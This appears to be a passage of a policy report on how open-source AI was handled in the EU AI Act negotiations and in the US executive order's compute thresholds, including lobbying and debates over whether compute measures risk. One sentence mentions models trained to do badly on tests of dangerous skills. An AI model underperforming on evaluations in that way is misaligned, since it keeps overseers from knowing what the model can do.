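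*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) put the average score at 58, up 21 points from 2023. Part of the increase came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but for the new edition they invited 19 developers to submit reports and scored the 14 that did. Companies with something to hide could stay out, and those that took part could disclose information they had never published. Developers still scored lowest on the resources used to build their models, at 46 per cent. OpenAI's score rose by only one point.

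### Degrees of openness and the need for a line

One reply to the charge of open-washing is that partly open models are still useful. Llama 2's downloadable weights gave researchers freedoms that GPT-4 did not. Liesenfeld and colleagues, who criticised loose claims of openness, still found every project they surveyed significantly more open than ChatGPT. Keeping a dataset secret does not cancel the benefits of publishing the weights. The legal paper *Unbundling AI Openness* argues that classing AI systems as simply "open" or "closed" leads to poor policy, because weights, data and architecture each affect innovation, security and accountability differently.

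Grading openness by component works better for describing a model than for writing an exemption. A law can attach different duties to different components, but a developer still has to know whether each one qualifies. If the test is vague, a company can publish only the parts it loses nothing by releasing and still claim the exemption. Supporters of gradations therefore needed to say which parts mattered for which rule. A regulator worried about copyright would ask for the training data, while one worried about biological weapons might see published weights as the problem.

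In an attempt to set a single standard, the OSI began consulting on AI in 2022 and published version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. An AI system qualifies if anyone may use it for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make that possible, the developer must provide the weights, the code used to train and run the system, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not always have to provide the data itself, because a hospital cannot publish patients' records, for example, and a developer may have no right to redistribute copyrighted text that it was able to train on.

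Many free-software advocates thought the compromise on data conceded too much. They argued that without the data, nobody can fully study or rebuild a model, and a developer can call a system open source while withholding its most important component. LAION's letter to Parliament had used the stricter definition, which includes data. Meta objected from the opposite direction, disputing that one definition could fit such complex systems. The compromise also has a practical weakness, because outsiders can't easily check whether a dataset's description is complete without seeing the data.

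The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* pointed out that the new definition was unnecessary for Llama, because the licences of the Llama 3 series still failed the old one. BLOOMZ came near the top of both rankings, but it would also fail under the strict rule on uses, because its licence prohibits a list of harmful uses. The OSI's definition did not settle what counts as open source in law, because the EU had already written its own test into the AI Act.

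## The open-source coalition in the EU AI Act talks, June to December 2023

The EU's rules for open models took shape in the six months after 14 June 2023, when the European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act. Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, gives the vote as 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions. This version was Parliament's negotiating position for the trilogue, the final talks with the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Commission, which had proposed the Act in 2021.

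The Commission had wanted to regulate AI by its use. A company selling software that ranks job applicants would have had strict duties, because hiring was on the list of high-risk uses, but the developer of a language model inside that software would have had none of its own. In late 2022 the Council extended many of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems, including open-source ones. Parliament wrote a separate article for foundation models instead of labeling them all high-risk, the outcome LAION had feared in its spring letter.

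### Article 28b and the open-source exemption

Parliament defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Under Article 28b, the developer of such a model would have had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and record the risks it could not remove;
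- use only data that it had checked for suitability and bias;
- test the model's performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity;
- limit energy use and make it possible to measure;
- write documentation for companies building on the model, and keep it for ten years;
- run a quality management system, meaning set procedures for ensuring and recording that it complied;
- register the model in an EU database.

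Developers of models that generate text, images, audio or video would also have had to tell people when they were interacting with an AI system, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

Under Article 28b, a developer would have had to comply before release but would not have needed an official's permission, so this was not licensing. The duties also did not depend on computing power, so the article would have covered a volunteer group's small model as fully as GPT-4. Parliament defined "large training runs" as those needing resources "above a very high threshold", but it gave no figure and did not use the term in Article 28b.

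Parliament did exempt some open-source AI. Article 2(5e) excluded "AI components" under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless a company supplied them as part of a system that was high-risk, banned or subject to transparency rules. The exemption did not apply to foundation models, so it would have covered a programmer who published a tool for cleaning data but not a university that published a language model.

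The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, were more favourable to open-source developers. According to one, posting an open-source component in a public repository did not count as placing it on the market. Since Article 28b applied only to models on the market or in service, a group that only uploaded its model might have been exempt. But the article expressly covered models under open-source licences, and judges can't use a recital to override an article, so volunteers could not safely rely on that reading. The same recital suggested that charging for technical support could make a release commercial, which would have mattered to a company like IBM.

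In *Deciphering Open Source in the EU AI Act*, Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), who worked at Hugging Face, still considered this progress because the 2021 draft had not mentioned open source. He thought it reasonable that a company using an open model to run a power station should have to meet the high-risk rules. But he objected to making a model's "power" the main test of whether to regulate it, and he expected foundation models to become a commodity within a few years.

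### What the six organisations asked for

Hugging Face and GitHub were among the six organisations that published a joint paper on 26 July, timed for the trilogue. GitHub had lobbied on the Act since 2021. In *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, GitHub says that its chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, had gone to Brussels to argue for exempting developers, and that it had joined a coalition letter to Parliament that spring. The July paper was more modest than Dohmke's speech.

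The signatories (Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future) made five requests, including one for a definition of "AI component", the term on which the exemption depended. The definition mattered for projects such as EleutherAI's Pythia, which consists of 16 language models, each published with 154 snapshots from different stages of training. Each snapshot is itself a model, so it was unclear whether EleutherAI would have had to register 16 foundation models or 2,464.

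The coalition also asked Parliament's negotiators to confirm in the articles that collaborating on open components, or posting them in a public repository, would not bring anyone under the Act. It backed Parliament's plan for an AI Office, a new EU body to coordinate enforcement, and wanted open-source developers to take part in the office's consultations. The coalition also wanted the research exemption to cover limited testing in real-world conditions. Parliament had excluded all such testing to prevent abuse of the exemption. Researchers often put a model online as a demonstration so that people who can't program can look for its faults, and the exclusion might have subjected a university's demonstration to the full rules.

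The fifth request was to adjust Article 28b to the developer's resources and the model's use. The signatories counted several hundred open models that already met Parliament's definition of a foundation model. They also pointed out that individuals owned nine of GitHub's 20 most popular generative AI projects, universities and startups nine, and large technology companies two. Peter Cihon of GitHub told VentureBeat that policymakers had in mind one kind of company, which keeps its model on its own machines and sells access through an interface.

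They singled out the quality management system as the biggest obstacle. In such a system, staff usually check a finished product against standards that depend on its purpose. EleutherAI's models were research artefacts that others would adapt, and a volunteer project could not pay people who knew both the law and the engineering. Parliament had allowed developers "the possibility to experiment" in meeting this duty, but a group without employees would have struggled to know which experiments were enough to meet it.

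The coalition's complaint about independent auditors was weaker. Its members feared having to hire outside specialists, but Article 28b referred to "independent experts", not auditors, and listed their involvement only as an example of a suitable method. The coalition also pointed out that outsiders can already audit an open model, but that does not guarantee that anyone will.

The signatories' objection to energy logging was harder to dismiss. They argued that only the operator of a computer can accurately measure its energy use. The more than 1,200 researchers who worked on the BLOOM model, for example, used a grant of time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Parliament also wanted models to allow measurement over their entire lifetime, but the developer of an open model cannot meter the computers of people who download it. Part of the energy duty would have taken effect only once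 the EU had published technical standards, which might have solved some of these problems.

The ten-year rule would also have been hard to apply to collaborations, which often form for one project and then dissolve, sometimes without becoming a legal entity. A platform such as Hugging Face could store their documents cheaply, but an official looking for the records would not have known whom to ask.

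### Basic duties for all, heavier ones above a threshold

The coalition accepted much of Article 28b. It agreed that every foundation model on the market or in service should meet the duties on risk assessment, data checks and documentation, and that generative models should meet the extra duties for them. This was a concession, because a company with a closed service can maintain safeguards against illegal content more easily than a developer whose users can remove them by fine-tuning.

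The remaining duties, such as quality management, energy measurement and registration, would apply to models supplied commercially or above a threshold. The AI Office would set the threshold based on current research and review it regularly. The coalition did not propose a number or a unit for it. A non-profit running a modest model for the public would have only the basic duties, while a startup of any size selling the same model would have all of them. If the non-profit's next model crossed the threshold, all the duties would apply to that model too.

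A group that only posted its model in a public repository might have escaped even the basic duties, if posting did not count as placing the model on the market. That depended on whether a foundation model was a "component", the word the signatories wanted defined. The signatories denied wanting this outcome. Paul Keller of Open Future, which wrote the paper with EleutherAI and the others, said the paper "explicitly does not propose a full-fledged exemption" for open foundation models. His summary tied the heavier duties to commercial supply alone and omitted the threshold.

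### Who would answer for misuse

If developers of open models had few obligations, it was fair to ask who would be responsible when somebody misused a model. When Creative Commons announced the paper it had signed with EleutherAI, it acknowledged that open-source AI can make "harmful uses of AI more accessible to more people". Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told VentureBeat that openness alone did not guarantee responsible development, though he thought it was necessary for responsible governance.

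The coalition argued that duties should fall on whoever turns a component into a product. In its view, a hospital supplier that builds a diagnostic tool on BLOOM should have to show that the tool is safe, because the supplier chooses the use, knows the patients' situation and earns the money. The signatories said the EU already treated ordinary software this way. In 2019 it had exempted open-source platforms from a duty to filter uploads for copyright infringement. Its proposals on cybersecurity and product liability spared open-source software supplied outside a commercial transaction, while a manufacturer that put free code into a product remained responsible for the product.

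This works for the hospital supplier but not for a swindler, who will not register as a provider. The police can prosecute him if they find him, but no company further down the chain will have tested the model or blocked his account. The coalition's reply therefore left Blumenthal and Hawley's argument about anonymous misuse largely unanswered.

The signatories themselves described another flaw in the comparison with software. A company can usually understand a free program by reading its source code, but to understand an AI model, they wrote, people need to know how the developer trained it and on what data. The hospital supplier would therefore depend on the developer's documentation, and Talat's warning about moving duties onto small firms would apply if the developer supplied none. The coalition had a good answer to this, because it wanted to keep the documentation duty for every foundation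 model on the market.

### Mistral and the three governments

During the autumn, the negotiators moved towards something similar to the coalition's plan. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* describes a tiered approach they had agreed earlier in the trilogue, with stricter rules for the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy then turned against this approach.

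Mistral had pressed for this. The company opened a Brussels office over the summer and put Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, in charge of its EU relations. According to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, a critical account of the industry's influence, O played a key part in persuading the French government to oppose rules for foundation models. He and René Obermann, the chair of Airbus, had also been among those who started a letter in which 150 European companies claimed that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and "technological sovereignty".

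Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had similar access in Berlin. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, reports that Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole German government at a cabinet retreat in August. In October officials from the three countries met technology companies at a summit, after which the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation". Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes how large American firms also lobbied to avoid or limit rules for foundation models. Social Europe reports that 86 per cent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI were with industry. These figures show who had access, but not whose arguments persuaded ministers. France and Germany also had their own reasons to want a national AI champion.

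Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, likened AI models to engines and argued that governments should regulate how people use them. In a statement quoted by Willison (2023), he compared models to the programming language C. People can use C to write malware, he said, and governments ban the malware but not the language. The comparison is reasonable for a model that helps someone write code they could have written anyway. It is a poor fit for the kind of model that Anderljung and colleagues feared, one that gives a beginner expert knowledge, because C comes with no instructions for attacking a computer.

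In mid-November, Italy, France and Germany set out their position in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a "non-paper", or informal document that governments circulate during negotiations. They argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications, opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to produce a model card for each model, a short document giving details such as the number of parameters, the intended use, known limits, and the results of tests for bias and security. An AI governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, but if developers repeatedly broke the codes without correcting themselves, the EU could create penalties after a further assessment.

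They also wrote that they were "opposed to a two-tier approach". According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, they reasoned that if the rules applied only to the largest providers, which were mostly American, customers might trust the smaller European ones less. Mistral would have avoided some paperwork under a tiered law, but its rivals could have advertised that they met a stricter standard.

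This was not the coalition's programme. The non-paper does not mention open source, and a closed European model would have had the same light duties as an open one. The coalition wanted binding duties from the outset and a heavier tier, and the governments opposed both. Under the coalition's plan, Mistral would have had every duty in Article 28b as soon as it supplied a model commercially. Both plans included model cards, which open-source developers already wrote voluntarily. A volunteer group would have had less to do under the governments' plan than under the coalition's, which it had helped to write, but it would also have learned much less about its closed competitors.

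Mistral's interest in openness also had limits. MLex reported in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that the company was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied to soften the Act. The partnership became public in February 2024, when Mistral also launched a closed model. The French centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly accused Cédric O and Mistral of trying to weaken the law, PYMNTS reported.

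The governments' change of position nearly stopped the talks. Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023) reports that Parliament's officials walked out after the three governments pressed Spain, which held the Council's presidency, to reopen the basic approach. A Reuters report carried by Euronews' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on the future of AI regulation* (2023) said the joint paper was expected to speed up the negotiations, whereas Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* suggested that a graduated compromise was becoming less likely. Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, urged the three governments not to give in to the industry, according to ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023). IAPP's *Countries offer conflicting resolutions on EU AI Act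 negotiations snag* (2023) quotes Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, as open to a compromise that changed the rules for models but kept the transparency duties.

### The December agreement and the 10^25 figure

The negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December, after talks that Corporate Europe Observatory says lasted 36 hours. The deal kept two tiers of obligations. Developers of all foundation models, now called general-purpose models, would have to document them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to evaluate and adversarially test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Open-source models below the higher tier were exempt from most of the documentation requirements. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training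 used more than 10^25 FLOP, though a developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold.

The EU's threshold was a tenth of the one in the American executive order, which President Biden had signed less than six weeks earlier. The Commission explained that it captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The EU seems to have chosen the number to cover those models, rather than by measuring how much computation makes a model dangerous. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so judging whether the threshold covered it relied on outside estimates. Epoch AI's estimate would put GPT-4 above the European threshold but well below the American one. The trilogue took place behind closed doors, so it is hard to say who first suggested the number.

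The chosen threshold was high enough to leave open developers plenty of room. By the usual formula, training the largest Llama 2 model took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a twelfth of the threshold. The most widely used open models of 2023 therefore fell into the lower tier.

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) and two other lobbying watchdogs complained the following March that general-purpose AI had been "largely exempted from the rules". Most models did lose the duties on risk assessment, data checks and quality management that Parliament's text had contained. But the three governments did not get what their paper had asked for either, because the two tiers survived and the duties were binding, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The governments' codes of conduct returned in a reduced form, as codes of practice that developers can follow to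 show that they comply.

### How much the coalition changed

The table compares the coalition's July requests with the terms agreed in December, in the wording that became law in 2024.

| July request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Define "AI component" | A recital describes components as software and data, including models, tools, services and processes |
| Keep posting in public repositories outside the Act | Posting does not by itself count as making money from a model, but general-purpose models released this way still have copyright and data-summary duties |
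| An AI Office that works with open-source developers | The Commission runs an AI Office, and the Act provides an advisory forum for interested groups |
| Include limited real-world testing in the research exemption | Research is exempt, but real-world testing is still excluded |
| Risk assessment, data checks and documentation for every foundation model | Documentation for most models, with open ones below the threshold largely excused; risk assessment only in the higher tier |
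| Quality management only for commercial models or those above a threshold | No such duty for general-purpose models |
| Ten-year records only for commercial models or those above a threshold | The rule binds only the EU representatives of foreign developers, and not those of open models below the threshold |
| A threshold that the AI Office sets and reviews | 10^25 FLOP, written into the law, which the Commission can change |

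The coalition got a version of most of what it asked for, but it was not necessarily responsible. Negotiators had other reasons to choose tiers, which were an obvious compromise between Parliament, which wanted duties for every foundation model, and governments that wanted almost none. Parliament had already used the idea of a computing threshold to define large training runs in June, before the July paper appeared.

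France, Germany and Italy also had far more leverage than the six organisations, which could offer drafting and expertise but had no votes. In the Council, four or more countries that together have more than 35 per cent of the EU's population can block a law. The three had nearly half the population between them, so they needed only one more government to block the Act.

The law is lighter in places than the coalition had proposed, which is the clearest sign that someone else influenced it. The coalition's six members had accepted that open developers should document their models, assess the risks and check their data. The negotiators excused most open developers from the documentation duty, and dropped risk assessment and data checks for everyone below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. They also stopped using the coalition's distinction between commercial and non-commercial supply to decide who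 faced heavier duties. That change benefited Mistral, which could now sell models below the threshold without those duties, more than EleutherAI, which was not selling anything.

The non-profits and GitHub have a better claim to an earlier success, Parliament's exemption for open components. Parliament had written the exemption by June 2023, after GitHub sent it recommendations and before Mistral opened its Brussels office. Other groups had lobbied for the same thing, so GitHub can't take all the credit. The final Act still exempts open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency rules.

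## The executive order's compute threshold and its critics, from October 2023

On 30 October 2023, while the EU's negotiators were still arguing about foundation models, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required companies to report to the government if they trained models using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold that the EU adopted in December. The order did not create the kind of licence that Altman or Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed, but investors and founders who favoured open models wrote to Biden within days to object.

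### What the order required

The order told the Secretary of Commerce to begin collecting reports within 90 days, using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or intending to, would have to keep the government informed about:

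- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from attack;
- who owned and possessed the models' weights, and how they protected those;
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done in response.

Until a federal standards body had written guidance on testing, companies had to report any test results they already had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself. A company that had not run such tests had nothing to report. Heim and Koessler thought the requirement would still push companies to test their models, because none would want to look irresponsible to its regulator.

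The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters, and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards. The Commerce Department was to set technical conditions for the reporting duty and update them regularly. Until it set them, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

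Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The interim threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second in one data centre, or about 101,000 H100 chips. At that peak, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. Falcon, the open model whose cost Kapoor and Narayanan had estimated, was trained on 384 chips with a combined peak about an eight-hundredth as high.

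The order did not give officials the power to refuse permission. The licence that Anderljung and colleagues proposed would have made a developer wait for a decision, whereas under the order Meta could have reported a training run and its test results and then published the weights. But the reporting questions suited open developers poorly, because a company that has published a model's weights can't say who possesses them and can no longer protect them.

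A separate section covered models with "widely available" weights. It described substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, such as users removing a model's safeguards. Commerce had 270 days to consult the public and send the president a report with policy recommendations. Its consultation notice, NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, followed in 2024. If the interim compute threshold also set the scope of the consultation, it covered no models that existed at the time.

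### How far open models were from the threshold

The largest Llama 2 model shows how high the threshold was. It had 70 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, so at six operations per parameter per token the run took

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations.

Meta's training run used 0.84 per cent of the order's threshold of 10^26 operations, so Meta could have done the run 119 times without reaching the threshold. To reach it in one run with the same text, Meta would have needed a model with more than 8 trillion parameters.

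Meta reported 3.3 million chip-hours for the whole Llama 2 family. Even if every chip was an A100 running constantly at its peak, the total would be about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, under 4 per cent of the threshold. Chips in real training run well below their peak.

The table compares this with Epoch AI's estimates, from mid-2025, for later and larger models.

| Model | Weights at release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^26 |
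|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | open | 8.4 × 10^23 | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
| Mistral Large 2 | open | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | open | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | closed | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64% |
| Grok-3 | closed | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% |

The threshold was closer than Llama 2's training compute suggests. A year after Llama 2, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 45 times as much compute to train. Meta's next model would need only 2.6 times as much compute as that to cross the threshold. An open developer with Meta's money therefore had good reason to care about the threshold in 2023, although EleutherAI had no such reason.

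Outsiders could not tell whether some closed models, such as GPT-4.5, exceeded the threshold. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's training compute from its test scores, but this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose compute it knew. A comment on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion titled *How to update if pre-training is dead*, implies 3 to 6 × 10^26 for the same model. GPT-4.5 may therefore have been comfortably below the threshold or several times above it. This uncertainty is an argument for the reporting duty, which would have let the government ask the developer.

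Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model estimated to have passed the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump had rescinded the order the month before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, so by Epoch's estimates no company released a general-purpose model above the threshold while the order was in force. The reporting requirement may still have applied to some company, because it covered training runs that were only planned.

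### The letter to Biden

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz organised the best-known protest. Press Herald reports that the firm sent Biden a letter whose signatories included Amjad Masad, who ran the coding company Replit, and Arthur Mensch of Mistral. In *Open Source AI*, posted on 3 November, McNamara (2023), an engineer who sympathised with the letter, wrote that the signatories, who also included researchers, were warning about possible restrictions on open-source AI.

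Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken huge investments from Big Tech and did not speak for most people in the industry. He said most engineers and founders were "the silent majority", too busy building to lobby, and that the order had shown them regulation could arrive sooner than they expected. The firm had its own investments to protect. Its co-founder Ben Horowitz told Axios that parts of the order, including its approach to open source, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture" (*AI startups and academics get louder in DC*, 2024).

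Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has founded several AI companies, argued more broadly in *Keep Open Source Free* (November 2023) that governments should regulate applications and leave the underlying technology alone. IBM's Montgomery had taken the same position in May.

Opponents of the threshold mainly objected that reporting would lead to licensing, that a fixed number would go out of date, and that small developers would bear the cost.

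The order's text gives some support to the fear of licensing. Besides the report on open weights, it asked the Secretary of Homeland Security for recommendations on "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help someone make weapons of mass destruction. A government with a list of every large training run would also find it easier to start requiring permission. But it might instead learn from that information that it doesn't need to require licences. The order ended before it was clear which would happen, and the Congressional Research Service describes a 2026 order as stopping short of formal licensing.

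Critics who objected to a fixed number were partly wrong, because the order called 10^26 an interim figure and told Commerce to keep revising it. But they were right about the trend. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 between its cautious and aggressive scenarios, and that more than 200 would by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 81 by the end of 2028. By then, a rule that Commerce designed for a handful of companies would apply to dozens of models, many of them no longer unusual.

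There are reasons to revise the threshold in either direction. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Cheaper chips and growing experience with harmless models are reasons to raise it. Someone worried about biological weapons would probably want a lower threshold and someone running a startup would want a higher one, so a promise to update it could reassure only one of them.

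The complaint about small developers is weakest at 10^26 operations, because a company that can pay for a training run of that size can also afford to write a report. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing alone would cost about $70 million, using what they call an optimistic price for chips. They cite evidence that the number of operations machine-learning chips deliver per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the cost would take about seven years to fall to $7 million. Even Mistral, whose chief executive signed the letter, stayed well below the threshold when it trained Mistral Large 2.

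Reaching the biological threshold of 10^23 operations cost only about $70,000 at the same price, which many university laboratories could afford. By 2024 the protein model xTrimoPGLM had used six times that much compute. Heim and Koessler were themselves unsure whether a threshold made sense for specialised biological tools, because so many people could cross it and because data quality matters more for such tools than for language models.

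The order's written definition also gave small developers reason to worry. Llama 2 70B had tens of billions of parameters, broad training data and many uses. Only the requirement that a model be dangerous clearly excluded it, and that requirement also covered any model that somebody could "easily" modify to be dangerous. The calculation shows that the interim threshold of 10^26 was harmless to small developers, but if Commerce had replaced it with conditions closer to this wording, developers of much smaller open models might have had to report.

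### Whether compute measures risk

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) made the fullest technical case against thresholds. Hooker ran a research lab at Cohere, which sells language models. She pointed out that neither the American nor the European rules gave a scientific reason for the number chosen. No model in use in July 2024 met the American threshold, although models already produced toxic text and leaked private data from their training. In her view, the policy rested on a belief that dangers would appear at a larger scale, and researchers had a poor record of predicting what would appear at which scale. Scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next word, but its ability at a given task can improve erratically or suddenly.

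Hooker also argued that small models were overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters had risen from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, and Cohere's own Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, which has 22 times as many parameters.

These comparisons count parameters, whereas the order counted operations. Meta trained the small Llama 3 8B on an enormous amount of text, which took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, nearly as many as Llama 2 70B. Part of what Hooker observed is therefore developers using the same compute differently. Falcon 180B supports her argument better, because its 3.5 trillion training tokens imply about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, five times as many as Llama 3 8B, and it performed worse. Better data and methods can clearly outweigh a fivefold difference in compute, but for a threshold as high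 as 10^26, the question is whether they can outweigh a hundredfold difference.

Her criticism of how compute would be measured was stronger. The order did not explain how to count the compute for a model that one company trained and another trained further, or for a product that chains several models together. A small firm might therefore have had to report after fine-tuning an open model that was already above the threshold. The lower threshold for biological models was also easy to avoid. If just under half of a model's training data were biological sequences, the data would not be "primarily" biological and the higher threshold would apply.

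Heim and Koessler also considered compute a crude guide to danger, but they thought Hooker had misunderstood what a threshold is for. Regulators often start with a crude test that is easy to apply. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, checks whether a pollutant exceeds a certain concentration before it studies a site in detail. A crude test should trigger only light duties, such as reporting. By this reasoning, 10^26 operations was a sensible trigger for the order's reporting requirement but would have been a poor basis for deciding whether a company could publish a model.

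They also argued that compute is hard to cheat on. A developer can train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous skills without making it much less useful, but cutting training compute while using the same methods produces a weaker model. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* counters that a threshold gives companies one more reason to find methods that need less compute. That is true, but companies were already looking for such methods because compute is so expensive, and avoiding a report adds little to their motive.

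Hooker proposed replacing the fixed threshold with a moving one that would pick out the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models on an index of several measures, much as the EU defines the risk of poverty relative to the median income. This would keep pace with the technology and guarantee regulators a manageable number of models to examine. But it would select some models every year even if all of them were harmless, and a developer could not tell before training whether its model would qualify, because that would depend on what everyone else released. Heim and Koessler wanted a measure that works before training, so that a company can have security in place before the weights exist. Much of the disagreement is about whether that early warning justifies using a cruder test.

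### What reasoning models changed

In autumn 2024, developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. To make one, a developer takes a model that has finished pre-training (the long main training run on text) and has it attempt problems whose answers a computer can check. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely.

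According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New post-training methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's illustration, instead of spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, a company could get an equally good model for $20 million and $2 million. Epoch calls the tenfold reduction a rough estimate that varies from test to test.

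Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5, though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. Every earlier numbered GPT had used more than the one before. According to Epoch, OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and lacked the time to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

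This weakens the case for 10^26 in particular. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* had defended thresholds by arguing that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. But Epoch AI found that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, or less than about 6.3 × 10^25. If that is right, most of the models a regulator would have wanted to know about could have stayed under the American threshold.

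It is less damaging to Heim and Koessler's general argument. They had predicted that improvements after the main training run would not let a model catch up with others trained on "orders of magnitude" more compute, and a tenfold saving is one order of magnitude. They had also suggested that regulators leave a margin of about tenfold for future improvements. Lowering 10^26 by that margin gives 10^25, the EU's threshold.

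Their advice on what to count has held up less well. They recommended counting only pre-training compute because later stages usually added about 1 per cent. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1 per cent of pre-training compute would equal it after eight months, though Epoch did not expect the growth to last much more than a year. A count that leaves this stage out could miss half of the training compute.

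Compute spent after training is even harder to regulate. A user can often get better answers by letting a model think for longer or by generating many answers and keeping the best. Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could lift a model trained below a threshold to the level of one above it. The gains level off, though, and a GPT-4-class model given 100,000 times the usual compute might not be able to use most of it. A threshold that counted this compute would have to depend on how people use a model as well as on how the developer built it. The company running a closed model could at least measure that use. Once the weights are public, each user decides how long the model thinks, and the developer has nothing to report. The user also has to pay for the extra compute, which gives some protection against amateurs but little against a government or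 a rich criminal group.

Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, as Stanford did with Alpaca, and get similar abilities with far less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this technique, called distillation, among the main ways a model could stay below a threshold. The loophole matters for open models because a small open model can be trained on the answers of a large closed one. Some defenders of thresholds acknowledge such gaps and want to close them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) still calls compute a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" way to pick out models for closer examination.

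### Whether an open-weight model has passed 10^26

By mid-2025, no open-weight model had reached the American threshold of 10^26 operations, on Epoch AI's estimates. Llama 3.1 405B was the largest open-weight model in its list of training runs above 10^25, at 38 per cent of the threshold. Meta was still training Llama 4 Behemoth, which Epoch put at 5.2 × 10^25, about half the threshold. Most downloadable models were far smaller. In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* found that most of the downloadable models it tracked had taken between 10^23 and 10^24 operations to train.

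The strongest open models since then have mostly come from Chinese developers that use much less compute. The LessWrong comment on GPT-4.5 estimates that pre-training took about 3 × 10^24 operations each for Kimi K2 and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1. Epoch AI later put Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10^24. As of July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run of any kind.

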